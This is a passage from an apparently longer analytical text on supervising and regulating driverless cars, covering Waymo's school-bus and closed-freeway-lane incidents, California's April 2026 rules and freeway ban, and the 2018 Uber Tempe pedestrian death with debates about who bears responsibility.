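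The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, one of them by a car that stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

Incidents clearly continued after the correction, but they may have become rarer. The original fault was on the road for about two months, and NHTSA's investigation then ran for nearly another year, so most incidents could have come after the correction even at a lower rate. The agency is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

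Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo as replying that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A citation requires someone to notice the violation and pursue it, and those months include the summer holidays.

NHTSA says it will assess the correction and look for the causes of the later incidents, which may include causes the recall did not address. The recall stopped cars from driving on when their software classified them as being in the bus's way, but it would not stop a car from driving on if a person had told it that the bus was inactive.

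The NTSB's investigation may reveal more about the agent's role. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB's recommendations will not be binding, and Koopman points out that NHTSA has often failed to respond satisfactorily to earlier ones.

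### The dispute over standards

No federal standard covers remote assistance, and Markey's office wants lawmakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. The office also objects that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. The Austin case is poor evidence for that complaint, because the agent was in Michigan.

Waymo's defence rests partly on its safety record. Waymo says in its letter that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. It also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors visited a centre, examined the training and confirmed that the work met an industry consortium's definition of remote assistance. They checked against a best practice that the industry wrote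 for itself, and Aurora says it led the effort to define the terms.

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. This is compatible with Waymo's crash figure because stopped buses are a very small part of driving, so a good average can hide poor performance around them. Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin, but Waymo's software was driving 3,000 other cars that could make the same mistake.

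Lawmakers who wanted a benchmark could regulate several things. One is a minimum ratio of agents to cars, which would be easy to inspect. In the example above, a rule of one agent for every 20 cars would require 150 agents, who could answer 450 requests a minute and would still fall behind in the blackout. With one for every 10 cars, the 300 agents would keep up easily, but on a normal day they would be busy only about a tenth of the time. The right ratio also changes whenever the software improves or the fleet moves to a harder city, so any fixed number would soon be out of date.

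A limit on delay makes sense for remote driving, where the safe delay depends on the car's speed, but it would do less for remote assistance. Markey's office acknowledges that no research has established how much delay makes advice dangerous, and a delay of milliseconds doesn't appear to have caused either the problems during the blackout or the Austin answer.

A limit on how long cars wait for help would better address what went wrong in San Francisco. A regulator could ask a company to show that its cars would get an answer quickly, or move out of traffic, even if a quarter of the fleet requested help at once. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that allows for overwhelmed remote assistants. In late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation, since disbanded, also recommended scenario planning for emergencies. But none of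 these rules would have corrected the error made by the agent in Michigan. To address such errors, a regulator would need to know how often agents give wrong answers to important questions.

Koopman, writing before the NTSB described the agent's mistake, focuses more on why the cars were still on the road than on how the helpers work. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses were picking up and dropping off children. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused, saying it believed its software changes were sufficient. Koopman notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or steered them away from buses, whose positions are available through tracking apps.

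Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, whereas Waymo faced no visible consequence from state regulators. He suggests something like the points system for human drivers. After repeated dangerous behaviour, a company would have to suspend its service or exclude the situation where it occurred from its cars' operational design domain (ODD). He also wants cars to be required to pass federal tests on high-risk rules, such as stopping for school buses, before going on the road.

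## Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes: California's power to restrict where they drive

In November 2026 California did roughly what Koopman recommends. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways because the company's cars kept driving into lanes closed for construction. Waymo could still carry passengers on other roads.

### Two recalls and a ban

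Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Fox News. In six events in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

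NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for a June recall of 3,871 cars, describes these events. Waymo updated the cars between June 16 and June 29. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25, before it finished the updates. Presumably it sent only updated cars, but the filing does not include that detail.

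Despite the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, Rivers reports, citing the next recall filing. On November 9, three cars entered a construction closure, which KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Rivers, another car briefly drove on the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic.

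The DMV's restriction took effect on November 11. It applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). By November 17, Waymo had also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

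Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and the other followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then briefly obstructed the officer. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system and able to use freeways without a driver, while the November recalls also included the sixth generation. Some coverage mistakenly gives the June figure for November.

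Reports also differ on what a November 6 software update changed. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the November filing as describing an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, gives that date for the update on police directions. Waymo may have released both changes that day. If the filing is accurate, the three cars near Burlingame entered the closure three days after an update meant to reduce such entries.

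As of November 30, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways.

### What the cars recognised

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. It said the software in the seven Bay Area cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, but it did not say how many cars each explanation applied to.

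In the second case, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software assigns a penalty of 50 to staying behind a hazard in its own lane and 30 to crossing a line of cones. The car will cross the cones, and the difference is too clear for the software to treat the choice as uncertain. A better camera would not help, because the mistake is in the penalties.

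Wilkins quotes the November filing as describing cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which could also cover both kinds of mistake.

The June filing does not mention any car requesting help before it entered a zone. It mentions remote assistance only in the remedy, where Waymo says its agents can now do more to help after a car has gone in. The cars most likely drove in without asking for help, though the filing is too short to rule out a request that went unanswered or was answered badly.

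Help on request can't prevent a car from entering a closed lane when it doesn't notice the closure. Suppose a fleet comes to 1,000 closed lanes, notices 990 of them and asks an agent about each of those. Even if every answer is correct, the cars still enter the other ten. Adding agents or answering faster wouldn't reduce that number. The company's records would show 990 requests handled correctly, because the cars never asked about the other ten lanes.

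Asking an agent for help is less useful at high speed, even when the car notices that it needs help. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels 290 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer. The Austin car could wait in front of the school bus, but a car on a freeway has to slow down in fast traffic or choose a lane before the agent replies.

Information from outside the car can make up for some of what its software misses. The Phoenix closures were planned, so their locations were known in advance. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify such closures and keep cars out of them. But a list of planned works will not include a police officer slowing traffic without warning.

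Waymo could also use the first car's mistake to prevent others from repeating it. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area entries happened on another. If a person or program had been checking for cars inside closed lanes, Waymo might have been able to keep the rest of the fleet off that road after the first entry. The filing gives only dates, so it is unclear whether the entries were far enough apart to allow this.

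### Why the DMV wanted powers short of revocation

Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. It had done this to two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

The first was Pony.ai, whose test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting off. Harmless rounding errors had probably caused the software to register a loss of the vehicle's position. The DMV revoked the permit, then reinstated it in late 2022 on condition that a safety driver be in the vehicle.

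The second was Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023, days after another state agency allowed Cruise to offer rides around the clock, its cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. Taking away the permit seemed too drastic, so the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked them into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet (about six metres).

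Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, because another vehicle may run into a car that has stopped in a traffic lane. But this car pulled over with a person trapped underneath, who would have been safer if it had stayed still. The car evidently did not detect where the person was. It might be better for a car that has hit someone to stay where it is until a human has confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it. This would sometimes block a lane for several minutes, which is acceptable after a collision of that kind.

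Cruise lost its permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. The Assembly's briefing links the loss to claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video of it before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

The human driver caused the first impact, but the DMV held Cruise responsible for what its car did next and for how the company described the crash. Cruise held the permits, and nobody was at the wheel of its car. Losing a permit is separate from compensation and criminal charges, which are matters for the courts.

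Waymo is in a similar position. It built the driving system, runs the service and owns every car in the June recall, so it has no separate owner or operator to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when different companies fill those roles, and the UK has chosen to name a responsible company in advance.

The new power to order a fleet cut probably would not have prevented the dragging, since Cruise had already halved its fleet. A smaller fleet encounters rare situations less often, but the remaining cars run the same software. The power to require a person in each car might have prevented it, because that person could have kept the car still.

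### The April 2026 rules as a specification of supervision

California's new rules require companies to reduce human supervision in stages. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it may apply to offer a commercial service. The California DMV says a company must complete 50,000 miles at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The Assembly's briefing describes the driverless phase only for heavy vehicles. According to the briefing, 100,000 of the 500,000 miles must be in California, and vehicles slower than 25 miles an hour need only 10,000 miles with a driver.

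This is a low bar for a light vehicle. If a company drove 50,000 miles without one failure of a certain kind, it could be 95 per cent confident only that such failures happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in late 2025, or 50,000 miles in just over four hours. At one failure every 17,000 miles, it would have about 120 failures a week.

The total also does not show where the miles were driven, so a car could complete all of them without coming to a closed freeway lane. The rules therefore require a safety case, of the kind the York guidance describes, covering hardware, software and operations. The safety case has to supply most of the evidence for rare situations.

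The requirements for remote staff include qualifications, training and permits. The company must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and the crews must be able to override a vehicle manually. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

These time limits let a firefighter act as a kind of supervisor who can catch a problem the car has missed. A similar message from a road crew could have kept cars out of the lanes near Burlingame, but only emergency officials have the power to send one. The DMV's announcement also includes no limit on how long a car may wait for its own remote assistant. Long waits of this kind were the problem in the San Francisco blackout.

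The DMV can now restrict a company without taking its permit. Each kind of restriction changes the supervision that the cars need or receive:

- **Smaller operational design domain.** The DMV can exclude places, types of road or kinds of weather, so that the cars no longer face the situation they handle badly.
- **Smaller fleet.** If the company keeps the same number of remote agents, halving the fleet gives each agent half as many cars.
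- **Shorter hours or lower speeds.** Cars might stay off the road when conditions are hardest, or drive slowly enough to leave time for a correction.
- **A person in the vehicle.** This brings back continuous watching, with its known weaknesses.

The freeway ban limits where the robotaxis may drive. Waymo used the same remedy after a flood-related recall in the spring, when it added weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA (2026). Such limits work even if nobody yet understands the fault, but only where the dangerous condition is easy to define. The DMV can define a freeway precisely, but it would have more trouble excluding lanes that look open but are closed.

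### How Waymo can get the freeways back

A company asks the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the problem. KQED reports that Waymo has to show that its corrective action is effective. Neither the Assembly's briefing nor KQED's report gives a fixed end date for the restriction or a numerical target for Waymo, so the DMV has to judge whether Waymo has done enough.

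A period in which no car enters a closed lane would be weak evidence by itself that a fix works. The recall figures for the autumn begin on October 1, more than three months after Waymo started returning cars to freeways. If no car entered a closed lane in those months, the June fix would have looked successful until October. The number of closures that cars pass matters more than the number of weeks. If cars passed 300 closed lanes without entering any, Waymo could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of entry was below about 1 per cent. If they had passed only ten, the rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent.

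Driverless cars that are banned from freeways can't be tested on closures there. Waymo could instead use simulations, a private track or cars with safety drivers. The restriction names only the commercial and driverless-testing permits, so testing with a driver on California freeways is presumably still allowed. Each time a safety driver had to steer away from the cones, Waymo would learn that the car had been about to enter a closed lane.

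The DMV could restore freeway access in stages. It could first allow trips with a human supervisor in the car, or by a limited number of cars, and loosen those limits as the cars handle more lane closures successfully. The competence-aware robot earns each level of autonomy in a similar way, but here a regulator would give the permission.

### What the new reports count

For years California measured progress by disengagements, the occasions when a car's autonomous mode switched off because it had detected a failure or because safety required it. In a test car, this often meant the driver took over. The new rules replace disengagement reports with three others and require companies to report their total mileage.

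| Report | Permits covered | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement (old) | Testing | Autonomous mode switching off for safety | All commercial driving |
| Immobilisation | Testing and commercial | A driverless car stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves it | A long stop that ends when the car drives on |
| Hard braking | Testing | A sharp loss of speed on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | A car that should have braked and did not |
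| System failure | Testing and commercial | A test driver taking over after a malfunction | A bad decision that the software makes confidently |

Like other intervention rates, disengagement rates depend on the road and the driver. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will report fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown. The reports also left out most of the driving that matters to the public. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's briefing, but it did not have to report disengagements on its commercial trips.

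The DMV asked about immobilisation because it had been learning of stuck cars from social media and the news. San Francisco officials had warned in 2023 that some stops lasted for hours, and that most reported incidents happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. Companies must now report how long the car was stopped, what they tried before a person moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. They must also report whether several of their cars were stuck at once. This gives the DMV a common definition of immobilisation, which May Mobility said did not exist for requests for help.

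However, the definition excludes a car that waits 20 minutes for remote advice and then drives away, because nobody had to drive or retrieve it. The Assembly's briefing gives the San Francisco blackout as an example of immobilisation, but also says that the Waymo cars ultimately completed their trips. Many of those stops might therefore not count under the rules' definition.

In a **hard-braking** event, a car slows by at least 3 metres a second (about 7 miles an hour), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Such events can show, before any crash, that a car recognises hazards late. They also affect the drivers behind. A study cited in the briefing found that 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But a company could reduce its count of hard-braking events by making its cars less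 sensitive, which might be an improvement or might make them brake too little.

System failure reports cover malfunctions that stop the driving system from working reliably, and they omit some mistakes that the old reports could capture. If a test car headed for a line of cones and the safety driver took the wheel, the old rules counted that as a disengagement. Under the new rules, the company has to report it only if misreading the cones counts as a malfunction, and the company could argue that nothing had broken.

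None of the three new reports is well suited to capturing the freeway entries. A driverless car that enters a closed lane at speed and leaves at the other end has not become stuck or necessarily braked hard, and it has no test driver to take over. The DMV would have to hear about it from the police, a road crew, a passenger or the company. If police give the company a notice for an alleged traffic violation, the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer believed the driving could have injured someone. The DMV can then request video and driving data, but this process depends on an officer having seen the car.

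### Waymo's defence and the DMV's reasons

Waymo has described the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. After the June recall, the company told Quartz (2026) that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while it made improvements. It also argues that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes in the autumn.

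The figures in the Assembly's briefing give the industry some support. Since 2021, companies nationwide have reported 218 crashes involving injury, of which 183 caused minor injuries and seven serious ones, and two deaths. A freeway ban could also in principle cause some injuries while preventing others, because it sends trips onto city streets, where they take longer and cars meet more pedestrians and cyclists.

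The absence of collisions in the closed lanes is weak evidence that entering them is safe. With no collisions in eleven entries, the true risk could still be as high as about 24 per cent per entry, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The people at risk are also different, since a closed lane may contain workers on foot who rely on the cones to keep vehicles out.

The DMV imposed the ban because it found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", as cars kept entering zones where workers and equipment were present. Its spokesperson pointed out that the latest entries came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. By November, Waymo had reported at least 24 entries since April, and its corrections had twice failed to stop them.

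## The prosecution of a human supervisor: the Uber test-car death in Tempe

California's regulators acted against the companies Cruise and Waymo, but after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, prosecutors charged only the employee in the driver's seat.

The pedestrian was Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in it as the "operator", Uber's term for the person who watched the road and took over if the software failed. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

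### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera facing Vasquez. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement | Vasquez's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Down, since about 6 seconds |
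| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still | Down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still | Down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or still | Down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still | Down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Still, partly in the car's lane | Down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Down, then up at about 1 second |
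| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | On the road |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. A program needs at least two positions of an object to work out its direction. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would follow the lane she was in.

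At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds there was no room to do so. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from her and would have had to decelerate at about 8.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. Uber had capped its software's braking at 7 metres per second squared, although the car could brake harder.

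Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. The delay gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash by the end of the delay, the car would only sound an alert and slow gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and braked after the impact.

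Immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed, but the reduction depended on another limit, which restricted how abruptly the software could apply the brakes. The car would still have been going about 35 miles an hour under the limit in force that night, compared with about 23, which is much easier to survive, under the looser limit Uber adopted later.

### An ordinary event the software did not allow for

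The crash happened within Uber's operational design domain (ODD) for testing in Tempe, which allowed mapped routes other than highways, speeds of up to 45 miles an hour, darkness, and most weather. But the software made no allowance for jaywalking. Away from a crosswalk, it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a crossing there only from the movement of someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

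Hawkins and colleagues concede that a hazard analysis covers only what the analysts can imagine, but Uber already knew that pedestrians might jaywalk in front of its cars. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that stood in for jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time.

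### What Uber had decided beforehand

Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its factory system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber and Volvo had both systems working together when testing resumed nine months after the crash.

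Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave the operator a tablet for recording events and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to save on labour, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), but Uber says cost was not a factor. The remaining operator had more to do, and nobody else was in the car to notice if they looked away.

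Uber banned phones and had a camera facing each operator, but managers seldom checked the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators using phones and fired nine of them. Two of the fired operators, one of whom had designed the office poster telling operators not to use their phones, told Wired that they would not have taken the photographs they were fired for if a second person had still been in the car. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

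Five days before Herzberg died, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers to complain that some drivers seemed poorly trained. He urged them to put a second operator back in each car and said a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely.

These decisions made one another more dangerous. Uber delayed the car's braking, which is easier to defend if an alert person is ready to act. But it relied on only one person to do so, even though the delay and the switched-off factory braking left the car less able to brake if that person failed.

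### Why watching a mostly reliable machine is hard

In 39 minutes on public roads that night, the car prompted Vasquez to take over once. She had completed the route 73 times. During the first loop that evening, on the stretch where Herzberg would later cross, she looked down for 26.5 seconds and nothing happened. Over the whole trip, she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

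The NTSB calls this automation complacency, a decline in how well people monitor a machine, typically because it seldom fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured the effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers did two manual tasks in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. They caught about 33 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low reliability. But people whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in either case, which supports having a second person do the recording.

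After the crash, Uber installed a camera that monitored the operator's eyes. If the operator looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager. Based on the NTSB's braking figures, a driver in Tempe had to be braking hard by about two seconds before impact to stop in time. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her about one second to look up, understand the scene and brake, and a chime after four seconds would have left her almost none. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, but only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more, so a three-second chime would not have sounded for the other 16.

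Keeping a person's eyes on the road may not be enough either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automated car did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. Telling people about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. The researchers concluded that drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

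Uber instructed operators to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was imminent, which could have encouraged the same hesitation. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The operator would probably have spent some of that time waiting to see whether the car would brake.

Uber also brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and cut its top test speed to 25 miles an hour. The lower speed may have been the most dependable change, because it gives operators more time to react even if they are no more attentive. Google had encountered the same problem of inattention in 2013, when it let employees commute in self-driving cars that they were supposed to watch. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Wired reports that Google ended the trial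 within weeks and decided to pursue full automation instead, the approach that Waymo inherited.

### Probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

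Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls this conclusion "highly surprising" because the NTSB had accepted the evidence that people lose vigilance when they monitor automation. The objection is fair if a probable cause is meant to identify the best thing to fix. In the same report, the NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency, and a company can plan for typical behaviour. But the NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. Prosecutors had to judge whether anyone had committed a crime.

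The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), wrote in a March letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the obstacle was the evidence or the law. Polk recommended expert analysis of the crash video, which probably did not match what a person in the driver's seat would have seen. The video makes the road look very dark, but investigators who visited at the same hour found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough.

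The case then returned to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Wired put the possible sentence at four to eight years in prison. On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

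Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at. Records show her personal phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told the NTSB she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction around the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee. If that is true, Uber's own messaging program distracted her, though she would still have been looking away from the road.

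At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty and cannot assign part of the guilt to a company that has not been charged, whereas a civil jury can divide damages by percentage. No jury did so in this case because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*), and later with other relatives.

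*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The stronger case against Vasquez is that her job was to watch without waiting for an alert, and that watching would probably have given her enough time to respond.

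### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what was happening and had enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the machine follows rules that the maker wrote. But a machine that learns can change its rules while it operates. Matthias argues that at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. In his view, society must then either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

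The Tempe crash fits this argument poorly. Nobody could have predicted how the software would label a woman pushing a bicycle at night, and those labels may have come from a part of the system that had learned from data. But Vasquez could have watched the road, and Uber chose the rule that discarded the woman's track, the one-second delay and the lack of any allowance for jaywalkers. Uber reversed these design choices after the crash.

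The argument is stronger for robots whose movements come directly from a large learned model, because engineers may find no single faulty rule. But people still choose where the robot works, what it does when it is unsure and who watches it. Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies to Matthias that whether anyone is responsible for such a machine depends on the arrangements people make, including the duties they give to those who design and deploy it. A manager who releases a machine that nobody can predict is responsible for that decision, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for letting it loose.

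The facts of Tempe mostly support Johnson. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable", and the Uber manager had emailed executives to warn that accidents were likely. Yet the people who made these decisions faced no legal consequences. Assigning blame is difficult partly because many employees each made a limited choice. An engineer who delayed the brakes could assume that the operator would be attentive, and a manager who removed the second operator could assume that the software was improving. Perhaps no individual's share amounted to a crime, but that is a reason to hold the company as a whole responsible, which prosecutors declined to do.

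### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where blame falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, in which public accounts emphasised the operators' errors over the design of the systems.

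Much of this matches the Tempe case. Uber made Vasquez the last safeguard in a system with few others. Days after the crash, its representatives told investigators that avoiding Herzberg had been her job, and she was the only person charged. But Elish's idea is about people with little control, and Vasquez could have prevented the crash by doing what Uber had trained her to do, so blaming her was partly justified.

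The operator's conduct explains why this car hit someone that night, but Uber's decisions had made such a crash likely sooner or later. The company employed 254 operators in Tempe and already knew that some of them used their phones. A fair account would blame both, but only the operator was prosecuted. The comparison also fits the financial liability poorly, because Uber paid the settlements. Legislators can keep criminal blame from falling on the nearest person by giving some drivers immunity, as the UK has chosen to do.

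### Could the car itself be responsible?

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that a machine can be accountable for harm without having a mind. If it interacts with its surroundings, acts without direct instruction and can change its own rules, it can be a source of moral harm, and people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. This avoids searching for a guilty human when there may be none. A practical argument for making robots legal persons, as companies are, is that a robot could then carry insurance and compensate victims without anyone having to prove which human was at fault.

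Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that a machine that cannot suffer cannot be held responsible, because holding someone responsible requires being able to punish them. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) warn in *Of, for, and by the People* that people could use a robot's legal personhood to shield themselves from liability.

Uber took its fleet off the road and rewrote the software, which is roughly what Floridi and Sanders recommend. This probably made the cars safer, but it was a repair, and calling it accountability adds little. The car also could not understand why it should have stopped, since its software never registered that a person was there.

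It is unclear which machine would be responsible, because the rest of Uber's fleet of this Volvo model ran the same software. All of those cars had the fault, although only one had hit anyone. Legal personhood for the machine could have given Uber another party to blame, and it would not have helped Herzberg's family, who could already claim against Uber and received settlements from it.

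## A driver-assistance system used off the roads it was designed for: the Key Largo crash

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a death between a driver and Tesla, which no jury did for Uber and its operator after Elaine Herzberg's death. Tesla's Autopilot had been steering the driver's car on a kind of road that Tesla's manual ruled out. The lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, raises the question of whether a company that states an operational design domain (ODD) must also prevent its system from working outside it.

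### The crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from home. The road has two lanes, no central divider, several curves and little lighting, and people often walk or stop along it. It ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Beth Bloom, the federal judge who presided over the case, sets out the disputed and undisputed facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

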